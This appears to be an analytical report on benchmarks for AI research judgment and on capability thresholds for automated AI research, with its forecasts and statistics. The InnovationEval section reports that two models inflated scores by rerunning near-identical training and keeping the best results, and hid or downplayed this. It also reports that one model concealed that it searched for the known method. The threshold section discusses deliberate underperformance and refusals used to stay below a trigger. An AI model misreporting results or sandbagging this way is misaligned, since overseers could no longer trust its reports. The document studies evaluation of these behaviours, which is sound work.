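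More generally, if the researcher is right with probability $h$ and the model with probability $m$, replacing the researcher changes the share of good decisions by

$$m - h$$

If Claude's mistakes are unrelated to the researcher's, the test measures $m$ but not $h$, so a high score can't show that Claude has better judgment than the researcher. The points where people go wrong are probably harder than average, so the score may be lower than $m$. It would then understate Claude's overall accuracy but still make Claude look too good compared with the researcher.

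An evaluator can correct for the selection by adding points where the researcher chose well, recording how often the model would have done worse there, and weighting the two groups by how common they are. Choosing points at random also corrects for it. Either way, the evaluator has to remove from the record anything that reveals how the decision turned out, because people usually recognise a bad decision only after seeing later results.

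A test on researchers' mistakes can show whether one version of Claude is better than another at the same points, even without a correction. It can also help show whether a model is useful as a second opinion. A researcher who can tell good advice from bad could benefit from a model that makes more mistakes than they do, as long as it makes different ones.

### Rediscovering a hidden method

Choosing one good step is easier than keeping a project on course for weeks. InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whole projects, gives an agent a problem that a recent paper solved but hides the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a language-model training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, 75 times the budget for a TasteVal task, and no internet access.

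The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that writes a faulty program receives a single low score, which doesn't show which part was wrong. But running the program often produces an error message too. SDPO gives the model that feedback and uses its better-informed predictions to train the same model without the feedback. This provides guidance on each part of the answer without a stronger model as a teacher.

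Each result is a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 percent of the gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements from rerunning the training, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

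Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the new method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Both models also described their supposed inventions in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

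Good researchers, including the best human experts in TasteVal, repeat experiments for the opposite reason, to learn which improvements are too small to trust. The models in InnovationEval evidently knew as much about random variation as those experts did, so an inability to interpret the results doesn't explain the false gains. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were deliberately cheating or confused. In either case, a laboratory would have to check every result itself, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

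### When the models already knew the method

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Testing them could no longer show whether they could invent the method, but it gave some evidence about their execution.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative results. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

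Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra's result supports this, since it had the right idea and still fell short. Fable 5.1's result is harder to classify. Its early versions of the method may have contained mistakes, which would be a failure of implementation, but giving up on a method that works was also a failure of judgment. A researcher who trusted the paper would have looked for a bug before concluding that the method didn't work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and the first attempt by Fable 5, the lack of a good idea is enough to explain the result, though they might have failed to implement one anyway.

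InnovationEval is harder than ordinary research because it compares each model with a method that worked well enough to become a paper, and leaves out the many groups that tried something else and failed. This selects for human success, whereas testing a model at points where a researcher made a mistake selects for human failure. No human researcher attempted the task under the same conditions, so it isn't clear that a good one would have achieved more than 15 percent. The benchmark also has only one hidden method so far.

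Fable 5 may have had another handicap. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they could not use the model for their main experiments because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Two unpublished questions

InnovationEval still gives agents a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues removed the score in what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The answer cannot be in the agent's training data, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

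They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits, each corresponding to a change in the model's weights that researchers can measure and combine with others. The second was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patients' records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has fallen, without knowing the right answers for the new data. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

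The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance of GPU time. They completed the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of hours of experiments and produced full papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Nearly all the coauthors who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

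The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

Both reviewers said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents ran into trouble only when they had to decide what their tests had shown.

The alarm agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the internal workings of such a model contain no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen agreed from experience that the particular signals the agent had tried don't work, so the individual results were probably right, but the agent was wrong to generalize from them. The alarm it recommended instead was close to existing methods. That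 alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The personality agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. It studied five traits, including cheerfulness and formality, chosen without a principled reason. To measure a trait, it mainly counted words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not its personality has changed in any deeper way, so the measure is close to circular. These choices would have made the study weak even if the code had been perfect. David Africa, one of the paper's authors, found the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

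The agents made poor use of good advice. Each had a reviewing agent that read only the finished paper, and across about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noticed the central flaw in the alarm paper, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agents responded by narrowing their claims, adding caveats and fixing many small problems. Neither started again with a new approach, although both had time and more than half of the money left.

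Both of the agents' papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviewing agent recognised this or would have rejected any paper. The rejections therefore do not clearly contradict SoundnessBench, where models approved most unsound proposals.

Other failures had little to do with choosing or interpreting experiments. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used a paid review it had been told to obtain. Kirgis and colleagues attribute such lapses to the agents losing track of instructions during the work. The writing was also so dense that the reviewers struggled to find the main results. A better set-up could fix many of these problems without improving the research itself. Poor use of time was partly a failure of judgment, which includes deciding when a question has had enough work, but the agents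 also seemed not to understand how much they could do in an hour.

### How much the two rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, twelve coauthors gave a median estimate of 30 percent for an agent's chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were right, both papers would still fail 49 percent of the time. NeurIPS also rejects most papers that people submit. The reviews are better evidence than the verdicts, because they identify specific errors and give scores near the bottom of the scale.

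The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released the reviews, and the agents' logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

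The software that ran the agents could also have held them back, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The model did better in that it found a real dataset that had shifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly, and it didn't produce anything new either.

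GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance in this project and honestly reported a negative result. In InnovationEval, the same model hid its repeated runs. The task may explain the difference, because InnovationEval set a numerical target and random variation between runs could help the model reach it. A model's honesty on one project is therefore weak evidence that it will report another honestly.

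Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, but its two papers in the shadow evaluations failed mainly because of how it chose and interpreted experiments. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the measure of success, and the Researcher saw a score after every run. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself what would count as an answer, and it did worst at this. Opus 5.5 did much better on TasteVal but has not yet had a shadow evaluation, so newer models may have narrowed this gap.

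## Why might a coding threshold need a judgment threshold beside it?

A warning threshold is a measured level of AI capability at which a laboratory or government must act. Coding is an obvious basis for one because models are good at it and many tests measure it. The argument for a second threshold, covering research judgment, is that faster coding speeds up research only until something else takes most of the time.

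In AI research, that is likely to be the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models and the rest went into experiments.

### A project with instant coding

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on running experiments. Better tools can shorten the coding, while a researcher with better judgment can spend less time on experiments because they choose well and need fewer of them.

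| Change | Coding days | Experiment days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Coding 10 times as fast | 3 | 70 | 1.37 |
| Coding 100 times as fast | 0.3 | 70 | 1.42 |
| Instant coding | 0 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Half the experiment time | 30 | 35 | 1.54 |
| Both of the last two | 0 | 35 | 2.86 |

If coding takes a share $c$ of the time and becomes $s_c$ times as fast, and experiments take the rest and become $s_e$ times as fast, the speed-up is

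$$\frac{1}{c/s_c + (1-c)/s_e}$$

Halving the experiment time helps more than making the coding instant. Most of the benefit of faster coding comes early. Once coding is ten times as fast, another tenfold improvement saves less than three days. A coding score could then keep rising while the project hardly sped up, so a laboratory watching only that score would learn little about its pace of research. Once coding is instant, though, each halving of the experiment time doubles the project's speed.

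TasteVal compares the processor time an expert and a model need to reach the same score, so a compute multiplier of 2 means the model halves the experiment time. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 would cut the 70 days of experiments to about 30, making the whole project 1.65 times as fast. That assumes the multiplier carries over to real projects and that the person the model replaces is as good as TasteVal's best experts.

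### What the example leaves out

The result depends on how the researcher spends the time. Instant coding saves more time than halving the experiments whenever coding takes more than a third of the project. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that coding and debugging took most of their time. If coding took 60 days and experiments 40, instant coding would make the project 2.5 times as fast, while halving the experiments would make it only 1.25 times as fast. The 30/70 split fits a laboratory where agents have already taken over much of the coding.

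The example also treats coding and experiments as separate, but good code makes experiments run faster. When code costs almost nothing, a laboratory with spare processors can run more experiments at once, or it can move to research that needs less computing. It is still unclear how far extra labour can replace computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, which they describe as inconclusive.

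The example leaves out time for reading, thinking and writing up, which would limit the speed-up further. It also leaves out the benefit of choosing a better project, even though a 70-day study of the right question can be worth more than a 35-day study of the wrong one. Finishing projects 1.5 times as fast also doesn't make AI progress 1.5 times as fast, because improvements usually get harder to find.

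### How the AI Futures Model separates the two skills

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste as separate skills. It is a three-stage forecast by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. If someone brought it back to the present day and gave it 5 percent of the project's computing power, it would be as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI.

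In the second stage, AI takes over research taste, which here means setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also do all the coding and has taste equal to the best human researcher's. The third stage covers how quickly AI improves itself, up to artificial superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

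The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how fast that taste improves afterward. Two laboratories could therefore cross the same coding threshold but wait very different lengths of time before AI could run their research. In the model, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the project runs short of computing power for experiments.

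The fastest scenarios usually involve a taste-only singularity. Suppose AI has taken over all of AI research, and from then on neither coding nor the supply of computing power improves. AI's research taste still gets better, which speeds up research. If each doubling of that speed takes less time than the one before, the result is a taste-only singularity. The length of each doubling relative to the previous one is

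$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles once, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress speeds up if $m$ is larger than $\beta$, which makes $b$ less than 1. In the December 2025 version, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, chose median values of 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, which give a $b$ of about 1.2. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 17. With a $b$ of 0.7, those two doublings would take about 8 and 6 months. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations with Lifland's settings.

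In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed how it predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive. The original method used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to replacing a coding staff. The project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimated that coding uplift was about 2 in mid-2026 and guessed that it would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. Coding 20 times as fast would speed up the 100-day project as a whole by a factor of only 1.40.

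### What TasteVal does to the forecast

Many of the model's numbers are guesses. For the rate at which taste improves, the original authors looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that guess with their own measurement. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since December 2025, while Kokotajlo's settings imply a doubling about every 8 points. They ran 10,000 simulations, each drawing the uncertain numbers at random:

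| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Changing this one input brings the median date forward by about a year and a half, from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because they need several assumptions:

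- The recent rate of improvement on TasteVal continues throughout the period of the forecast.
- The parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.
- Taste improves as fast in frontier research, with its many large experiments running at once, as it does in small experiments run one at a time.
- Kokotajlo's other settings, from August 2026, are right.

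The assumption about unmeasured skills is the hardest to defend. Newer models were no better at judging safety proposals in TASTE, and most models in SnyderBench improved much more at designing studies than at choosing questions. If models improve more slowly at choosing questions, the forecast overstates the effect.

TasteVal's measurement is also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 points implied by Kokotajlo's settings, so the original guess could still be right.

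The AI Futures Project reacted more cautiously to early results from P-Zero Research, Jaffe and Sherburn's organisation. On the model's scale for how fast taste improves, Lifland raised his median from 2.1 to 2.3, and Kokotajlo kept his at 3. Their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

The substitution suggests that this kind of forecast depends heavily on how fast research taste improves, which no coding test measures. It is only weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

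### When would AI progress sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a related question with a simpler model. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. It depends on a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research, which leads to better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

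$$r \times x \times k > 1$$

The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The response of capability to better algorithms, $k$, is about 6.5, meaning that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining term, $x$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. For the product to exceed 1, $x$ must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154.

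Each ECI point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. The best models gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so the average effect is

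$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

This is below 0.154, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 0.09 is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If that figure replaced theirs and nothing else changed, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 0.07. The estimate of 0.09 would then exceed the threshold.

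### Adding experimental taste

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI helps research only by making AI researchers more productive for the computing power they use. They leave research taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second effect, because better taste also gets more progress out of the computing power spent on experiments. The condition becomes

$$\gamma S_K + t S_E > 0.154$$

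Here $S_K$ is the share of research spending spent on running AI researchers, and $S_E$ is the share spent on experiments directed by AI. One more ECI point makes AI researchers more productive by $\gamma$, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. It also makes experiments more productive by $t$, and a doubling every 4.6 points gives $t = \ln 2/4.6 = 0.151$.

If $\gamma$ is 0.225, in the middle of the range, and a fully automated laboratory divides its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments, the left side is 0.11 without taste, well below the threshold. With taste it is 0.19, so the acceleration sustains itself.

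If the laboratory splits its spending equally among human researchers, AI researchers and experiments, the left side is 0.075 without taste and 0.125 with it, so it stays below the threshold even if AI directs every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn find that when people receive a third of the spending, the acceleration can sustain itself only if $\gamma$ is in the upper half of its range. It can't sustain itself if experiments take more than about 30 percent of the spending.

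The calculation assumes that improvements on TasteVal carry over to frontier research and that $\gamma$ doesn't already include the benefits of experimental taste. It is also imprecise because TasteVal's interval is wide. If the compute multiplier doubled only every 8.8 points, the fully automated laboratory would score 0.152 and just miss the threshold. If it doubled every 3.1 points, the laboratory with human researchers would score 0.150 and also just miss it.

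A judgment score alone therefore can't show that progress is about to sustain itself. In this model, that depends on how good AI's judgment is and how much of the research AI carries out, and the second depends partly on coding. This is a reason to monitor both, and to read a judgment score alongside figures on how a laboratory spends its money. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers.

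They also describe how rapid progress could be temporary. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that step to 5 units makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, but improving it further can never make the process more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. A laboratory that saw such a burst of progress could mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration. Knowing whether AI's judgment was also improving on the harder problems would help the laboratory tell the difference.

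### What the laboratories' thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

One threshold is met if Anthropic concludes that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" while costing no more than five times as much. This threshold covers both coding and judgment, because the scientists' work includes choosing and interpreting experiments. A model that coded perfectly but had poor judgment would not meet it.

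The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic counts this as having happened if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering caused much of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, and that the trend will lead to still faster progress. Because this measures overall speed, it doesn't matter whether the acceleration comes from better code or better ideas.

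Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In the 100-day project, instant coding wouldn't even double the speed of the research.

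OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat automated AI research as an important capability to track in their safety frameworks, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out.

In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. The policy allows this because its wording is "observe or expect". Expected progress has to be forecast, and the AI Futures Model shows how much a forecast can depend on the estimate of research taste. Judgment can therefore affect whether a laboratory meets a threshold for overall speed, even when the threshold doesn't mention judgment.

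Anthropic's earlier thresholds were lower. From March 2025, its policy had two levels for AI research, one of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The current policy has only the one demanding threshold, but says it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder consequences. These could include a judgment threshold and a coding threshold.

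### The case for a single threshold

A coding threshold might be enough if judgment improves along with coding. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that by the time AI agents made coding 10 or 100 times as fast, research taste should also be improving significantly. With the settings Kokotajlo used then, AI would have the taste of a median researcher at an AI company when coding was about ten times as fast, so a coding threshold set at that point would also give warning of that level of taste.

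Events since then suggest that the link is looser. By mid-2026, Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift was only about 2, yet early results from P-Zero Research already put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at experimental taste. A threshold at a tenfold coding speed-up would have given no warning of that. The comparison is imperfect because P-Zero Research's tests use small, easily scored tasks, while coding uplift measures the effect on real work.

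The same results can also support the idea that the two skills rise together. Brendan Halstead, who also co-wrote the AI Futures Model, took them as evidence that human-level coding was closer too. But if each skill only roughly predicts the other, a laboratory that measures both is less likely to be surprised.

Separating the skills also makes forecasts more complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill. METR warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting, or matching past data too closely to predict well. Changing one uncertain number in the AI Futures Model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That number concerned time horizons, which now have less weight in the model, but estimates of research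 taste could cause the same problem. But METR lists the missing distinction as a limitation of its model, so it isn't claiming that coding and taste are the same.

Another objection is that AI may not need good judgment to speed up research a great deal. If AI took over a laboratory's coding, the human researchers would have more time to think about which experiments to run. A judgment threshold might then come too late, because much of the acceleration would happen while people were still making the decisions. This is a good reason to keep a coding threshold but a weaker reason to rely on it alone, since coding scores provide little information about what happens after agents have taken over the coding.

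The strongest alternative to a judgment threshold is a measure of overall speed. It covers coding, judgment and anything else that matters, without requiring anyone to define research taste. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about their own model. They need to know only how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, which may be measurable without fully understanding what the AI is good at.

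The drawback is that a laboratory can observe a doubling of progress only after it has happened, and must then work out how much of the change came from AI rather than from new staff or processors. Acting on expected progress avoids this delay but requires evidence about future progress. A judgment test could provide some of that evidence even if it never became a threshold of its own.

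## Could any current measure anchor a judgment threshold?

A test can be good enough for comparing models and still be a poor basis for a rule that forces a laboratory to act. To serve as a trigger, a measure of research judgment should meet five conditions:

- Its scores rise when models get better at real research, not just at the test.
- It is precise enough that a laboratory and its critics would agree on whether a model has crossed the line.
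- Training a model for the test doesn't inflate its score, and a model can't easily lower its score by underperforming on purpose.
- It gives enough warning for people to prepare.
- Outsiders can run it, because a laboratory may lose money when a trigger delays its models.

Precision matters partly because laboratories may be tempted to reinterpret their own rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects laboratories to act on an obviously risky model that hasn't technically crossed the threshold. A clear rule would at least make it visible when a laboratory changes or ignores a threshold its model has crossed.

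### How the candidates compare

| Test | Link to real research | Precision | Protection against gaming | Warning time | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Real experiments, but small and easy to score | Within a factor of about 2 | Secret tasks, checks for cheating | Good, since scores began far below expert level | An outside group runs it |
| Score forecasts (Bansal and colleagues) | Real results of small code changes | R² within about 0.1 | Needs new experiments each time | Unknown, with no expert score | Easy |
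| TASTE | Expert opinion only | Within 10 points | Limited access, but easy to fail on purpose | Unclear, since most models are near chance | On request |
| SoundnessBench | Conference reviews | Within 3 points | Weak, since the reviews are online | Some | Easy |
| rTaste | Real experiments, but AI-written labels | Within 10 points | Uses new papers | Unknown, with no expert score | Possible |
| InnovationEval | A whole project | One hidden method | Fails once models have read the paper | Little | Possible, but needs 3,000 GPU hours |
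| Shadow evaluations | A whole project, judged by specialists | Two papers | Unpublished answers | Little | Needs the papers' authors |

TasteVal comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The shadow evaluations, in which agents work on the question of an unpublished paper, look more like real research, but two papers are too few to base a rule on. The shadow evaluations and InnovationEval would also give little warning, because an agent that did well on them could already carry out much of a research project alone.

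TasteVal should also stay useful for longer than most tests. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted a task only if the best achievable score was far beyond what an expert could reach in the time allowed. A test without that headroom stops being informative once models reach the top score. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

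### How many questions would be enough?

On a test with $n$ independent pairs, a model with accuracy $p$ has a 95 percent margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent on TASTE's 92 pairs, with a margin of error of 10 points, so its true accuracy could be from 50 to 70 percent. Baig and colleagues found that experts agreed with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time, and on 92 pairs that estimate has a margin of 9 points. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 17-point gap between the model and the experts has a margin of about 13 points. The experts are very probably better, but the true gap could be as small as 4 points or as large as 30.

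A margin of 3 points near 75 percent accuracy would be more useful for a trigger. It requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 800$$

TASTE took about an hour of researchers' time per usable pair, so ten researchers could produce 800 pairs in about two working weeks. They would also need many new proposals, because 800 pairs drawn from TASTE's 135 would repeat many of the same judgments instead of adding independent ones.

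With 1,099 proposals, SoundnessBench is already large enough to give a model's score on the equivalent pairwise measure a margin of error of about 3 points. But that precision isn't enough to make it a good trigger, because most of its labels come from reviewers who had read the finished papers.

Adding tasks to TasteVal would help more than adding runs, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks. With 32 tasks, the interval would be roughly half as wide on a logarithmic scale, so a score would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and build, so 24 new ones would take about 720 hours. Two expert attempts at each new task, at the average cost of $9,123 per attempt, would cost about $440,000. That is affordable for a test that could decide when a leading laboratory may use its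 best model.

### Which rules would have fired already?

Suppose a model crosses the judgment threshold when the lower end of its 95 percent interval on TasteVal is above the expert baseline of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 would already have crossed it, because its interval starts at 1.15. Claude Fable 5.1 would not, as its interval starts at 0.76 when every model and the experts are compared on the same seven tasks.

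That comparison uses seven tasks because both models refused to do the eighth. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. If a rule counted refusals as failures, a laboratory could keep its model below the threshold by training it to refuse tasks. Ignoring refusals would still let the laboratory lower the model's score by having it refuse only the tasks it does best. A threshold rule therefore needs a fixed policy on refusals, and perhaps tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

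Four of the models in the main comparison, including Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5.0, would have triggered a rule based on the central estimate alone. The stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to trigger. With intervals this wide, a model needs a measured multiplier of about 2 before the lower end of its interval passes 1. If the multiplier doubles every three months, this happens about three months after models reach the expert level. With 32 tasks, the delay would be about six weeks.

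The expert baseline also depends on who the experts are and how many attempt each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read about their task's field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Because only the best attempt at each task counts, recruiting five experts per task instead of two or three would probably have raised the baseline, and Opus 5.5 might not have passed it so clearly.

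On TASTE, a natural rule is that a model "matches experts". One reading is that the model is not significantly worse than the experts. On 92 pairs, 59 correct answers (64 percent) would then be enough. A model with a true accuracy of 60 percent would reach that score by luck about a quarter of the time, so a small, noisy test would set off the trigger too easily.

The rule could instead require the lower end of the model's interval to exceed 77 percent. The model would then need 78 correct answers, or 85 percent. A model exactly as good as the experts would fail about 95 percent of the time. With 800 pairs, the required score would fall to about 80 percent. Fable 5's score of 60 percent doesn't satisfy either version of the rule.

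### How much warning would a trigger give?

The right level for a trigger depends on how long people need to respond. Suppose a laboratory wants stronger security in place before its models reach a compute multiplier of $D$, and the work takes $T$ months from the day of the test. If the multiplier doubles every $d$ months, the trigger should be at

$$L = D \times 2^{-T/d}$$

If $D$ is 4, $T$ is 6 and $d$ is 3, the trigger should be at 1, the level of the experts. But the 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the right level could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.7. The lower figure is only a little above GPT-5.2's score, and the higher one is about the same as Fable 5.1's. Uncertainty about the trend is therefore as serious a problem as uncertainty about any one model.

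During a compulsory wait of 60 days, a multiplier that doubles every three months would grow 1.6-fold, and over 90 days it would double. Across the whole interval for the doubling time, growth over 60 to 90 days could range from 1.3-fold to 3.3-fold. Final scores on TasteVal, which double every 14.6 months, would rise by only 10 to 15 percent in the same period.

These figures assume the trend continues during the wait. A rule that kept the newest model out of research should slow the trend, but older models and human researchers would keep working.

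### False alarms, misses and combined tests

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires for a model that hasn't reached the intended level. A miss occurs when it fails to fire for a model that has. Requiring several tests to agree reduces false alarms but makes misses more common. Suppose there are three tests, each of which alone gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time and a miss 20 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent:

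| Trigger fires when | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is positive | 27% | 1% |
| At least two are positive | 3% | 10% |
| All three are positive | 0.1% | 49% |

Requiring a model to pass two of the three tests works only if all three measure the same thing, and TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills. Newer models have improved quickly at designing experiments, which TasteVal tests, but have shown no consistent progress at judging safety proposals, which TASTE tests. A rule that required expert-level scores on both would therefore depend entirely on TASTE and might not be triggered for years.

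It could then miss a dangerous acceleration. METR made a related point in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. If AI carried out all the research, including running experiments and analysing results, progress could speed up massively even if people still chose the overall direction. The argument was hypothetical, not a finding about who sets Anthropic's research agenda. If it is right, a trigger shouldn't wait until models are good at choosing problems.

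It makes more sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. An expert-level score on TasteVal could be enough to require a laboratory to run more realistic tests, such as shadow evaluations, and let outsiders examine how it uses the model. A false alarm would then waste some money and time. Delaying a model would require stronger evidence, such as a good result on those tests or signs that research inside the laboratory was speeding up.

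Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a rule has a 2.5 percent chance of firing wrongly for each model and a laboratory tests ten models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22 percent. Because every model faces the same eight tasks on TasteVal, the rule could also fire wrongly for one model after another.

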